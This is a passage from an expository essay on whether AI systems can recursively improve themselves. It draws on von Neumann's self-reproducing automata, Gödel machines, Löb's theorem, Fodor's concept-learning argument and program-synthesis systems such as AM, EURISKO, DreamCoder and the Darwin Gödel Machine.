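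Company researchers see unreleased models and internal data, which METR's study suggests gives them an advantage in judging the pace. They also have more reason to believe in what they are building. The interviews took place before most of the acceleration METR measured, so some of the doubters may have changed their minds. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

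Nearly all of this disagreement is about speed, so it leaves open whether the loop will produce a new kind of intelligence.

### Abilities that no test includes

The capability index estimates C from benchmarks, each written to test an ability that somebody had thought of. If a model gained an ability that none of the benchmarks required, C would stay the same. If C rises twice as fast, that therefore means only that models are improving faster at the abilities the benchmarks test.

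An unexpected ability might show up indirectly. Suppose a model's other scores imply that it should get 5% on some very hard benchmark, and it gets 60%. No single value of C in the formula would fit all these scores, so the developers would have a reason to look more closely. They might find that the model was doing something new, that the answers had leaked into its training data, or that somebody had trained it on similar problems. This clue would appear only if an existing benchmark happened to need the new ability.

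Designers are already running short of tests for the abilities they know about. Anthropic says that AIs had a success rate of about 20% in 2024 on one benchmark, which involves rerunning the code behind a published paper and reproducing its results, and that they saturated it fifteen months later. In its August risk report, the company lowered its confidence in its assessment of AI's effect on research because its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026). METR's latest capability update as of 20 November was titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

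The known remedy for saturation, though expensive, is to write harder tasks of the same sort, such as reproducing ten papers instead of one. This does not help test for an ability that nobody has conceived of, because nobody knows what a task that required it would look like.

METR's time horizons have a further limit, since they rate each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. If a task required a higher kind of intelligence than ours, no person could complete it in any practical amount of time, so it could not be rated or included in the measurements. OpenAI's comparison with a research engineer likewise cannot measure a system's ability to do such tasks.

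This limit applies only partly to unsolved problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as open conjectures in mathematics. An AI that proves one has done something no person has yet done, and mathematicians or a proof-checking program can confirm the proof. But the AI might have found it through a long search that people could have matched with enough time and help.

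## What a system can prove or predict about its own successor

Benchmarks compare systems that already exist, but a system about to build its successor would ideally know beforehand that the successor will be better. Several mathematical results address how much it can know. An older worry is that a machine might be unable to build anything more complex than itself.

### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann took up this worry in lectures in 1949, which Arthur Burks later edited for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). He noticed that two opposite answers both seem obvious. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another apparently has to contain a full description of it and instructions for assembling it, so each generation should be simpler than the last. Yet living things descend from far simpler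 ancestors.

He concluded that machines with fewer than some minimum number of parts can build only machines simpler than themselves. Above that minimum, they can build machines as complex as themselves or more so, and the process can become "explosive" if properly arranged. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions for machines made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part.

He used "complexity" to mean roughly what a machine can do, and he admitted that the notion was vague, so the threshold is a conjecture. But he could describe a machine that reproduces itself. It floats among spare parts and has a constructor that builds any machine from a description, a copier that duplicates descriptions, a controller, and a tape that describes all three. The controller first has the copier make two copies of the tape. The constructor then uses up one copy to build a new machine, and the controller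 attaches the other to that machine. The tape doesn't need to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it without interpreting it.

If the tape also describes an extra device, the offspring will have this device even if its parent did not. In that sense the offspring is more complex, but the design was already on the tape, and von Neumann accepted that a description of a machine is as complex as the machine. A random error in the description of the extra device can produce a new device, which later generations inherit. An error in the description of the constructor, copier or controller makes the offspring sterile.

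Von Neumann's design shows that reproduction need not degrade a machine and that offspring can inherit changes, but not that the changes will be improvements. He also asked whether machines could evolve from less efficient to more efficient types, but said the question needed a clearer definition of efficiency.

### A program that contains its own description

A computer program can use von Neumann's trick too. This one, in the language Python, prints its own text exactly:

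```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template. The second line inserts the template into itself and prints the result. The symbol %r means "insert the text here, in quotation marks", \n starts a new line, and %% prints as a single percent sign. The program contains a shorter description of itself and a rule for expanding it. No program could contain a complete literal copy of itself as one of its parts, because that part would have to be as long as the whole.

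The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version in 1938. Let f be any computable procedure that turns one program into another and always finishes. Then there is a program e such that

$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}$$

which means that e behaves exactly like the program that f makes out of e. If f turns each program x into one that prints x, then e prints itself. If f turns x into one that simulates x for a thousand steps, then e simulates itself for a thousand steps. A program can therefore examine, test or revise its own code without any paradox. But having the code is not the same as knowing what a changed version of it will do.

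### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, used self-reference of this kind to design a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with a program in two parts. One part is an ordinary problem solver, which acts in the environment and earns reward. The other searches for proofs.
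2. The program includes axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, whatever its designers know about the environment, and the goal. The goal is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.
3. The searcher tries out many small programs that propose a rewrite and try to prove something about it. Shorter ones get more running time.
4. The machine accepts a rewrite only if it finds a proof that switching to it at a stated time gives higher expected reward than carrying on with the search.
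5. If that time has not yet passed, the machine runs the rewrite, which can change any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

The comparison in the fourth step is strict because it includes better rewrites the machine could find by waiting. Suppose the machine has a million steps left and earns one unit of reward every ten steps. A rewrite that takes 1,000 steps to install would let it earn one unit every five steps, for a total of 199,800 instead of 100,000. But it would also delete the proof searcher. If another 5,000 steps of searching would find a rewrite that earns a unit every two steps, waiting would earn 497,500 in total. The machine could not then prove that it should switch now, unless its axioms were wrong.

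Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal in the sense that making it is better than waiting for any alternative the searcher might find. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. If they are consistent but describe the environment wrongly, the machine may prove that a harmful change is worth making.

The Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too long. Schmidhuber thinks this should not worry us, since people cannot do much either if no proof exists. That seems wrong, because engineers constantly test and adopt changes whose value they cannot prove. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) notes that the full design has been very hard to build and that practical systems lack its guarantees. The Darwin Gödel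 Machine, for example, replaces proof with testing.

Requiring proof also favours some improvements over others. It is easiest to prove the value of a rewrite that only makes part of the program faster, because the new version can do everything the old one could, but sooner. Schmidhuber's example is doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. A new way of forming hypotheses might be worth far more, but its value would depend on facts about the world that may not follow from the axioms. A Gödel machine could therefore keep improving for a long time without reaching a higher kind of intelligence, even if one small change would have been enough.

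### Why no procedure can judge every change

Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program meets some standard of performance, and that a program Q meets it. For any other program R, we can write a new program that runs R and then, if R finishes, does exactly what Q does. The new program meets the standard if R finishes, but fails if R runs forever, because it never gives an answer. The checker could therefore determine whether R finishes, which Turing proved no program can do for every R.

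The theorem allows a checker that gives a correct verdict on many changes and no verdict on the rest. A system that adopts only the changes its checker approves will miss some good ones, but it can still improve.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by simulating each program for a limited number of steps and judging it on what happens in that time. Schmidhuber similarly argues that the theorem's infinite range of cases hardly matters for machines with a limited life. But a program that behaves perfectly for a million steps and goes wrong on the next one would pass a check that stops after a million steps.

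### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Suppose an AI acts only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It could build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms but finds proofs much faster. The original AI cannot check the successor's future actions one by one, so it needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe.

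A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out such a guarantee. It says that if a formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", then it can already prove P. Let P be the statement that a particular action is safe. The AI can show that the successor's proof of P would be trustworthy only if it can prove P itself. A guarantee covering every action would therefore let the AI prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones, which would make its proofs worthless.

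Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this obstacle for self-modifying AI in 2013. One way round it is to give the AI an extra axiom stating that everything provable from the original axioms is true. The AI can then trust a successor that uses only the original axioms, but that successor can trust only a system with still weaker axioms. An AI that starts with ten layers of such axioms can therefore approve only ten generations of successors, each with fewer layers than the last. Zhang and colleagues mention a probabilistic method that partly avoids the problem, but their own design provides only approximate trust over a limited number of steps.

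Löb's theorem is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants proof that an unlimited series of successors will be safe, but much less of one for someone who will accept good evidence. A mathematician cannot prove that her own methods of reasoning are sound, but she can sensibly hire a student who reasons as she does, because those methods have worked well so far.

### Predicting a more capable successor

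Anyone who could predict every move a chess champion would make could play as well as the champion by making those moves. A weaker player therefore cannot predict them all. Similarly, a system cannot predict every action of a successor more capable than itself. Writers on AI call this Vingean uncertainty, after Vinge, who thought that people could not foresee what superhuman minds would do.

The uncertainty is more about actions than results, since the weaker player can be fairly sure that the champion will win. Unpredictability alone is not a sign of intelligence, because a player who picked moves at random would be even harder to predict and would lose.

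Vingean uncertainty takes a different form when the successor is only faster, because the old system could still work out each of the successor's choices, though too late for the result to count as a prediction. If the successor's intelligence were of a higher kind, no practical amount of extra time would let the old system work them out.

People can choose a better system without being able to predict what it will do. Chess programmers play a new version of their program against the old one. If the new version wins 550 games out of 1,000 with no draws, it is very probably better, because if the two were equally good, it would win at least that many only about once in a thousand such matches. This works because anyone who knows the rules can see who has won. Choosing a successor is much harder for a system that can neither predict what the successor will do nor judge the results.

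### How much complexity a closed program can add

Von Neumann's remark that a builder must contain a description of what it builds has a precise version. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, as in the Legg–Hutter score. Suppose that a program p receives nothing from outside and makes no random choices, and that it outputs its successor q after n steps. Anyone can then produce q from three things: p, the number n, and a fixed set of instructions that says "run this program for this many steps and print its output". So

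$$K(q) \le K(p) + K(n) + c$$

where c is the length of the fixed instructions, which is the same for every p and n. (This assumes programs written so that the computer can tell where each one ends.)

The number n adds very little. Even for a run of about a trillion steps, K(n) is at most around 50 bits, or about six letters of text. So without outside information, a program can hardly raise the complexity of its successors. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar logarithmic limit from a 2010 paper by Mahoney.

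This limits self-improvement less than it seems to, because K measures how much information something contains, not what it can do. A large file of random digits has enormous complexity but no abilities. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. If its random choices had come from a short formula, anyone could have recreated the final player from the original program and the number of steps, so its complexity would have hardly changed even though its ability rose enormously.

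A mind like ours also doesn't seem to need an especially long program. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit into 750 megabytes and cover the whole body as well as the brain. A model with a hundred billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. The genome doesn't produce a mind on its own, since it works inside a living cell and a child then learns from the world. But the comparison suggests that current AI systems are not limited by the length of their programs.

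Real systems also take in information from outside. An AI that reads one gigabyte of experimental data receives eight billion bits, while a closed program gains about 50 bits from running a trillion steps. Random mutation let von Neumann's machines exceed the limit in a similar way, because the errors came from outside the machines.

The bound does limit a closed program, which cannot work out which species live in a particular lake unless it already contains that information. The bound would therefore stop a sealed self-improvement loop from reaching a higher kind of intelligence that required a great deal of such knowledge, but not one that depended on a method that fits into a short program.

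A loop can also fall far short of the bound. When each generation of AI models trains on text written by the previous one, rare patterns tend to disappear, which researchers call model collapse. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a loss of information that would affect even a system with perfect knowledge of itself.

### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues propose that self-improvement has a threshold much like von Neumann's. To pass it, a system would need introspection. They use the word to mean the ability of a system to simulate its own operation well enough to find and correct faults, and not to mean consciousness.

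Their formal model uses Kleene's recursion theorem to let a program recover its own code. The program simulates that code for a limited number of steps, scores the result, and outputs a modified program that does the same. They conjecture that a system in this model can keep modifying itself only if it starts with this structure. They add that the structure doesn't guarantee better performance, which also depends on the scoring and on how the program chooses its modifications.

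They prove that such a program can turn itself into any other program in a finite number of changes. The proof uses a scorer that accepts everything and a program that works through every possible string in order, so reaching one particular string of 1,000 bits could take about 10³⁰¹ changes. A superintelligent program would be among those strings, but the proof doesn't help to find it. The result is compatible with the information bound because n can now be large enough to contain the missing information itself.

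They also prove a kind of converse, that any finite system able to make every possible edit to itself must contain a compact description of itself and a part that expands the description. One possible edit changes nothing, and to make it the system must output its entire code. Since the system cannot contain a literal copy of itself, it has to generate one, as the self-printing program does.

This theorem assumes that nobody gives the system its own code and that the system computes each change itself. The first assumption fails if a laboratory gives an AI the files that contain its weights and training code. Zhang and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't then apply, but say that such a system is not improving autonomously. That may be a fair use of "autonomously", but the theorem still does not cover the loop that AI companies are working on.

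Evolution is a counterexample to the second assumption. Organisms carry a description of themselves in their genes, but they don't compute their own mutations. Blind mutation, with selection to keep what worked, still produced human intelligence, though Zhang and colleagues treat blind change as the degenerative case, below the threshold. At most, their argument shows that introspection is necessary for one way of improving.

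#### What the experiments show

Published experiments on how well current AI models can assess themselves have had mixed results. Binder and colleagues found in 2025 that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it, which suggests that the first model had some information about itself that the second lacked. Song and colleagues tested 21 models the same year and found no such advantage when the models reported their own judgements about language. Larger models are better at predicting which questions they can answer, but models often fail to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse.

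Zhang and colleagues call this "quasi-introspection". They conclude that nobody has shown current models to have introspection in the full sense, which is a weaker claim than that the models lack it. The experiments mostly test what a model can report about itself, whereas the theorem is about access to code. An AI with poor insight into its own reasoning could still open and edit a file of its weights.

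They also argue that current systems are badly built for introspection, partly because a model has far too many weights to read at once. This is a real limit on today's systems. They argue less convincingly that a description of the weights could only be approximate because weights are numbers. A computer stores each weight as a finite string of bits and can copy it exactly. Predicting what a change to the weights will do is much harder than copying them. Human designers cannot predict this reliably either, so they train the changed model and test it.

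### When uncertainty holds back improvement

Rice's theorem, Löb's theorem and Vingean uncertainty limit what a system can know about its successor in advance. They limit improvement only if the system needs that knowledge before it can accept a successor, as a Gödel machine does. Only the information bound limits the successor directly, and it applies only to a program that receives no information from outside. The thresholds proposed by von Neumann and by Zhang and colleagues would also limit improvement, but nobody has proved that they apply to real AI systems.

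A system can improve a great deal even if no single change is certain to help. If each change a laboratory adopts has a 90% chance of raising performance by 5% and a 10% chance of lowering it by 5%, performance will typically rise about sevenfold after fifty changes. But uncertainty matters much more when mistakes are permanent. If each change has a 1% chance of doing hidden, irreparable damage, the chance that at least one of the fifty does so is about 40%.

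Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement is stronger where the checks on a model's work are stronger. They rank these checks by reliability, from formal verifiers down to a model's unaided judgement of its own work. But every check depends on a prior decision about what deserves evaluation, which Chen and colleagues treat as a separate problem that better verification does not solve.

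## Whether a system can acquire a concept it cannot yet represent

To look deliberately for an ability it lacks, a system has to describe that ability in terms it already has. Plato raised the same difficulty in his dialogue *Meno*. After Socrates and Meno fail to define virtue, Socrates wants to keep looking, and Meno asks how he can look for something when he doesn't know at all what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma, which Haslanger quotes in *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*: we can't search for what we know, because we already know it, or for what we don't know, because we don't know what to look for.

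The usual reply is that a person can understand a question without knowing the answer. Someone can look for the smallest prime number above a million without knowing that it is 1,000,003, because the description is enough to recognise it. But this works only if the searcher can already state the question. A person with no concept of division could not look for prime numbers. Plato's own solution was that the soul knew everything before birth, so learning is remembering.

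A self-improving AI frames its hypotheses using a stock of concepts or basic operations, called its representation. If a higher kind of intelligence needs a concept outside this representation, the AI faces Meno's problem, because it would have to acquire the concept without first being able to describe it.

### Fodor's argument

Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that nobody can learn a concept they cannot already represent. He defended the argument in October 1975 at Royaumont Abbey in France, during a debate between Noam Chomsky and the psychologist Jean Piaget. The debate appeared as a book in 1980. Piaget thought that children build more powerful ways of thinking out of weaker ones as they grow. *Ever since language and learning*, a later account of the debate, sides with Fodor.

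*fodor on concepts* (2013) retells Fodor's example of a person learning the invented word "miv". An experimenter shows the person cards and rewards each correct answer about which ones are miv. Suppose that a card is miv if it is red or square. The learner guesses that miv cards are the red ones, finds that a blue square is miv too, and revises the guess. To arrive at "red or square", the learner must already have the concepts of red, square and "or". The learner therefore learns only which combination of these concepts the word stands for.

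The general argument goes like this:

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it covers and test them against experience.
2. A learner can frame a hypothesis only in concepts that it already has.
3. If those concepts are enough to express the new one, learning it doesn't let the learner express anything more than before.
4. If they are not enough, the learner cannot frame the right hypothesis, and so cannot learn the concept.
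5. So learning never produces a richer representation than the one the learner started with.

Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, compare this with a programming language. No program written in Python lets Python express something it could not express before. They add that the argument also covers learning without explicit guessing. Training a neural network changes only its weights, and the designers fixed the range of possible settings when they chose its structure.

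Fodor also claimed that most everyday concepts have no definition in simpler terms. He concluded that people don't learn them, and accepted that even the concept of a carburettor must be innate. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have prepared us for every future invention. Putnam's objection makes Fodor's conclusion hard to believe but, as Rule and Piantadosi say, it doesn't show where the reasoning goes wrong.

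By 2005 Fodor thought his argument didn't need the claim about definitions. He presented a new version at a symposium, transcribed in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005). If "bachelor" just means "unmarried man", a learner testing that hypothesis has to think about being an unmarried man, and anyone who can do that already has the concept. On this argument, people cannot learn even the concepts that have definitions. One reply is that the learner may acquire the concept by framing the hypothesis. A child who knew about men and about marriage might not have combined the two until then.

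The psychologist Jean Mandler replied at the same symposium that babies don't test hypotheses at all. She thinks they redescribe what they see, using about sixteen innate terms such as "up", "contact" and "container". Their first concept of an animal is of something that starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically and reacts to other things from a distance. Mandler's account is a plausible alternative to hypothesis testing, but it doesn't explain how a mind could get a richer vocabulary, because the babies' descriptions still use a fixed one.

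### How children learn to count

Susan Carey, a psychologist at Harvard, argues in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) that children do acquire richer representations. *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011) explains her best-known case, counting, step by step.

Babies can keep track of up to three or four individual objects. They can also estimate the size of larger groups, but too roughly to tell 10 from 11. Neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. American middle-class children learn to recite the number words shortly after their second birthday, but at first "one, two, three, four" means no more to them than "a, b, c, d". They learn what "one" means, then "two" seven to nine months later, then "three" and "four". Finally, a year and a half to two years after they first recite the list, they notice that going one word further along it matches adding one more object, and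 they extend this to the rest of the list. They now know what "seven" means, although nobody has defined it in terms available to a baby.

Carey calls the process Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The number words start as placeholders whose only meaning comes from their relations to one another. The learner then gives them more meaning through analogies with what is already familiar.

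Scientists have to invent their own placeholders, whereas children get theirs from adults, so scientists are closer to the position of an AI looking for a concept that nobody has. Johannes Kepler suspected that the sun somehow made the planets move. He coined the term *vis motrix* for whatever the sun gave off, and worked out many of its details over several years through analogies with light and magnetism. Newton's concept of gravity descends from it. Kepler's case also partly answers Meno, because he could frame the description "whatever the sun does to the planets" without the concept of gravity, and it was definite enough to guide his search.

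The philosopher Georges Rey objects in *Innate and Learned* that bootstrapping presupposes the expressive power it is meant to explain. To conclude that each number word on the list means one more than the last, a child must already be able to think about the next word, one more object and every word on a list. If so, the child could have expressed the meaning of "seven" all along by combining these ideas.

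Rey seems to be right about what the child could express in principle, since Carey herself attributes the gain to combining several older abilities. But a two-year-old who has the concept of seven only in this sense still can't hand over seven spoons when asked. Rule and Piantadosi quote Carey's reply that Rey's way of talking about possessing concepts is "unproblematic, but empty", because it implies that we are born with every concept we will ever use.

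Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, agree with Carey that people can learn new basic concepts, but think bootstrapping is only one way to do so. They had earlier proposed that a child who sees an unfamiliar animal notices its shape and forms a new mental symbol for whatever kind of thing it is. The child can then find out what the kind is like, much as Kepler did with his force.

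### What a learner can reach in practice

Rule and Piantadosi answer Fodor by separating what a mind can express in principle from what it can reach in practice. They believe, like Deutsch, that people are universal computers. If so, people can already express every concept that any computation could produce, and there is no richer representation for them to learn. In practice, though, a mind can handle only a limited amount at once. Suppose it can combine at most five symbols. It then cannot form a concept that requires six. If it first names two groups of three symbols, the same concept requires only the two names, and the mind can form it.

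A larger invented example shows how much this can save. A system has eight basic operations, and the concept that it needs is one particular sequence of twenty of them. The number of such sequences is

$$8^{20} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{18}$$

A computer that tried a billion sequences a second would need about 36 years to go through every twenty-step sequence of eight operations. But suppose the concept consists of one ten-step routine used twice. There are only 8¹⁰, or about a billion, ten-step sequences, which the computer can try in about a second. Once the system has found the routine and named it as a ninth operation, the concept is one of 9² = 81 two-step sequences.

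The time saved is even greater for longer concepts. Suppose that a forty-step concept consists of the twenty-step one used twice. Finding it from the basic operations would take about 40 billion billion years. A system that had named both the routine and the twenty-step concept would have ten operations and need to check only 100 two-step sequences.

Rule and Piantadosi conclude that possessing a concept is a matter of degree. They measure it as the total information in the concept minus the information the learner still needs to pick it out. They illustrate this with a word processor that has nineteen unlabelled buttons, each of which types one chapter of *The Hobbit*. The text contains about 587,000 bits of information, but a user needs only about 57 to press the buttons in the right order. In the earlier twenty-step example, the concept contains 60 bits, three for each step. After naming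 the routine, the system needs only about six more bits, so it possesses roughly nine-tenths of a concept it has never formed. Meno's dilemma leaves out this possibility because it depends on the assumption that we either know a thing or don't.

### Why a system would keep the routine

The calculation leaves out a difficulty. When the computer goes through the ten-step sequences, the concept that uses the routine is still unknown. If the computer tests only whether a sequence is the finished concept, it will reject the routine along with the other billion sequences.

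Keeping every sequence doesn't help, because a system that named all the ten-step sequences would still have about 10¹⁸ pairs to try, as many as the sequences it had to search at the start. If it kept only a thousand, including the right one, it would have about a million pairs to try. But a thousand picked at random would include the right one only about once in a million attempts. The system therefore needs some basis for selecting the useful routine.

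A system might have a reason to save a routine needed for an unknown concept if the routine solved an easier problem by itself or appeared in the solutions to several other problems. For example, writing out a ten-symbol routine twice takes twenty symbols. Naming it takes ten symbols for the definition and one for each use, or twelve in all, so a system that tried to keep its solutions short would save it. The system would have neither reason to save a routine that was useful only in the unknown concept.

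A system can also save too many routines. If it added a thousand irrelevant ones to its eight operations and gave them all equal weight, it would face about 10⁶⁰ twenty-step sequences instead of 10¹⁸. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that people have a similar problem, in that our tendency to think about space and time as Newton did may make relativity harder to learn.

### AM and EURISKO

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat ran into these problems in the 1970s with AM, a program that invented mathematical concepts. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* describes how he gave it some elementary ideas about sets and 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding what to try next and which results are interesting. In one hour it rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also found the theorem that each whole number above 1 breaks down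 into primes in only one way. Many of its other inventions were useless, such as an operation that checked whether two things were equal and then put the answer, true or false, into a set.

AM stored each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language LISP, and made new concepts by changing the code. For example, code that multiplies two numbers becomes code for squaring when the same number is used for both. AM saved the concepts its heuristics rated as interesting, so it could keep a concept before the concept had led to anything.

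The program eventually stopped producing good ideas. As it moved into new areas of mathematics, it needed new heuristics and could not find any powerful ones. Lenat expected to solve this by letting it invent heuristics the same way it invented concepts, but the new heuristics were almost always useless or harmful.

While building a successor to AM, Lenat found that AM's success had depended on how well its representation happened to fit elementary mathematics, as he explains in *EURISKO*. LISP has close ties to the foundations of mathematics, so a small change to the code for one mathematical concept often produces another. It has no such ties to heuristics, and a small change to a heuristic's code usually produces nonsense. In 1984, Lenat and Brown developed this diagnosis in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* and concluded that representation is crucial to forming theories.

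For the successor, EURISKO, Lenat designed a language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties. A small change to one slot now usually produced a meaningful new rule. EURISKO could also add new kinds of slot, so it was an early example of a program that extended its own representation.

EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game called Traveller. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, describes the national championship held in California in July 1981, where each player brought a fleet designed on an imaginary budget of a trillion credits. Designing a single ship meant weighing some fifty factors. Lenat won with a fleet that he and EURISKO had designed together, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit.

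EURISKO could also rewrite the code that controlled it, but Lenat reports that this always led to bugs. Lenat, rather than the program, noticed that LISP was the wrong language for heuristics, and he designed most of the new one. AM could invent concepts within its representation, but it had no way to discover that the representation was limiting it.

The diagnosis is plausible, but it comes mainly from the person who built the programs. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich complained that nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why AM succeeded and failed. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, accepts Lenat's explanation and notes that the super-mathematicians that seemed likely to follow AM never appeared.

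There is also a more general reason to expect a program like AM to become less productive over time. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat calls heuristics "compiled hindsight". A rule about which ideas are worth keeping is based on what has worked so far, so it is least reliable in a field unlike any before it. A higher kind of intelligence might well require ideas from such a field.

### Programs that build their own libraries

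DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, has a more systematic way of choosing what to keep. It starts with a few basic operations and a collection of tasks, such as rearranging lists of numbers. It searches for short programs that solve the tasks, then looks for pieces of code that the solutions share. If naming a piece would make the solutions shorter overall, DreamCoder adds it to a library and can then use it like a basic operation. It also trains a neural network to predict which routines will help with a new task, then retries the tasks it could not solve before.

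After several rounds, DreamCoder had routines built from other routines. It learned to sort a list using one that found the nth-largest number, which in turn relied on simpler ones. Written in the original operations, the sorting program would have been far too long to find by trying every possibility. Rule and Piantadosi cite this work as evidence that a learner with limited resources can come to express more over time. But DreamCoder's progress depended on the tasks people gave it, because it kept routines that were useful in tasks it had already solved. If people had left out the easier problems, it might have had nothing from which to build the harder solutions.

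Language-model agents now build libraries too. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, saved each working piece of code as a named skill and combined old skills into new ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that tests changes to itself instead of proving that they help, started with two simple tools and wrote better ones for viewing and editing files. Its score on a benchmark of programming problems rose from 20% to 50%.

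The design of the Darwin Gödel Machine also partly explains why a system would keep something before it is useful. The machine saves every version that can still edit code, including those with low scores, and sometimes builds on them later. Some ancestors of its best version had scored worse than the versions they came from. Saving low-scoring versions protects changes that look bad at first, but there are so many possible changes that the machine can save only a tiny fraction.

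Both agents change only the harness. This extends what the whole system can do in practice, but the idea for each new tool still has to come from the model.

### What Fodor's argument rules out

Even if Fodor is right, his argument rules out only acquiring a new concept by framing it as a hypothesis and testing it. He said that people might acquire concepts without learning them, for example through a bump on the head, a drug or brain surgery. Such changes are rarely useful to people, but AI laboratories routinely change a system's machinery. They enlarge a network, alter its structure or train it on a new kind of data without first stating the concepts they hope will result. Our ancestors also acquired new concepts through evolution, which doesn't involve framing hypotheses.

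His argument also assumes that a learner builds concepts only out of other concepts. Rule and Piantadosi think the parts are probably simpler, just as a letter in a computer's memory consists of bits rather than smaller letters. Training a neural network works at this lower level. Some setting of an untrained network's weights would let it answer questions about chemistry, so in Rey's sense it already has the concepts of chemistry. But it can't answer those questions until training finds that setting, and the training procedure doesn't need the concepts to find it.

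The argument still implies a limit on how far a system can aim at a new concept. If describing the concept requires having it, the system cannot search for it by description. It can still start from a placeholder, as Kepler did, or change itself without knowing what will result and keep the changes that improve its performance on some test. The test doesn't have to contain the concept. For example, someone could reward a system for predicting where the planets will be next year without mentioning gravity. A mind that was cognitively closed in McGinn's sense could overcome this limit through such changes if they altered how it forms concepts.

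Building a library is not by itself an ability of a higher kind, because the working test allows the lesser thinker to keep notes. Even without notes, a thousand computers could find the twenty-step concept by brute force in about two weeks. But no practical number of computers could find the forty-step concept without first saving the right routines. If the system rejects those routines under its selection criterion, every copy will reject them too, so more time or copies won't help. Changing the criterion could then give the system an ability of a higher kind, even though it could have expressed the concept in principle from the beginning.

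## Why designers may not recognise what is missing

If a laboratory's tests reject the changes that would lead to a new ability, its designers need at least a rough idea of the ability to rewrite the tests. They may lack that idea even if people use the ability every day, because people can't describe everything they do. The system may also have the ability already but fail to show it in tests. Or no person may ever have had the ability. Each case needs a different remedy, but designers can easily mistake one for another.

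### Abilities that people have but cannot describe

Most cyclists can't say how they stay upright. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi worked it out in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A cyclist who begins to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right, and riding along the resulting curve brings the bicycle upright again. If the speed is v and the bicycle leans at an angle θ, the curve needs a radius of about

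$$r = \frac{v^2}{g \tan\theta}$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres a second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. At half that speed it is about 7 metres. Cyclists make this adjustment constantly without knowing the formula, and nobody learns to cycle by studying it. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and later remarked that "we can know more than we can tell".

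Engineers who build an AI one ability at a time tend to start with the abilities they can describe. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed the result in the 1980s, when it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving around. The usual explanation of Moravec's paradox is that evolution refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so we use them without effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and we notice it because we find it difficult. In 1966 a group at MIT planned to build a significant part of a visual system over one summer, but it took the field decades.

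Designers in this position see a system fail at something that a small child finds easy. They may not know why it fails, but they know something is missing because they can watch a person do the task.

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, describes a problem that is harder to notice, which is that researchers may misunderstand what an ability consists of and so leave part of it out of their tests. Sloman (2001), in *Evolvable Biologically Plausible Visual Architectures*, illustrates this with two ambiguous drawings. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to switch between two orientations. This fits the view of the vision scientist David Marr that sight mainly serves to provide information about shapes and their arrangement in space. The other drawing looks like either a duck or a rabbit. When it switches, no line or surface seems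 to move, but the bill turns into ears and the animal faces the other way. A machine that reconstructed shapes perfectly could pass every test that a follower of Marr might set and still be unable to recognise that an animal was facing in any direction.

Looking inward doesn't help much, because people are unaware of most of their own visual processing. We don't notice, for example, that we use the apparent flow of the scene around us to control our posture.

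Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, makes a similar case about thinking. Suppose a man believes there are fairies in his garden and wants to keep them happy. To predict what he will do, you have to represent his belief accurately without adopting it yourself. Sloman points out that a mechanism for keeping such thoughts separate from your own beliefs would also help with planning, storytelling and reasoning about what might have happened. Designers who tested these four skills separately might find a weakness in each without recognising that the same missing ability explains them all.

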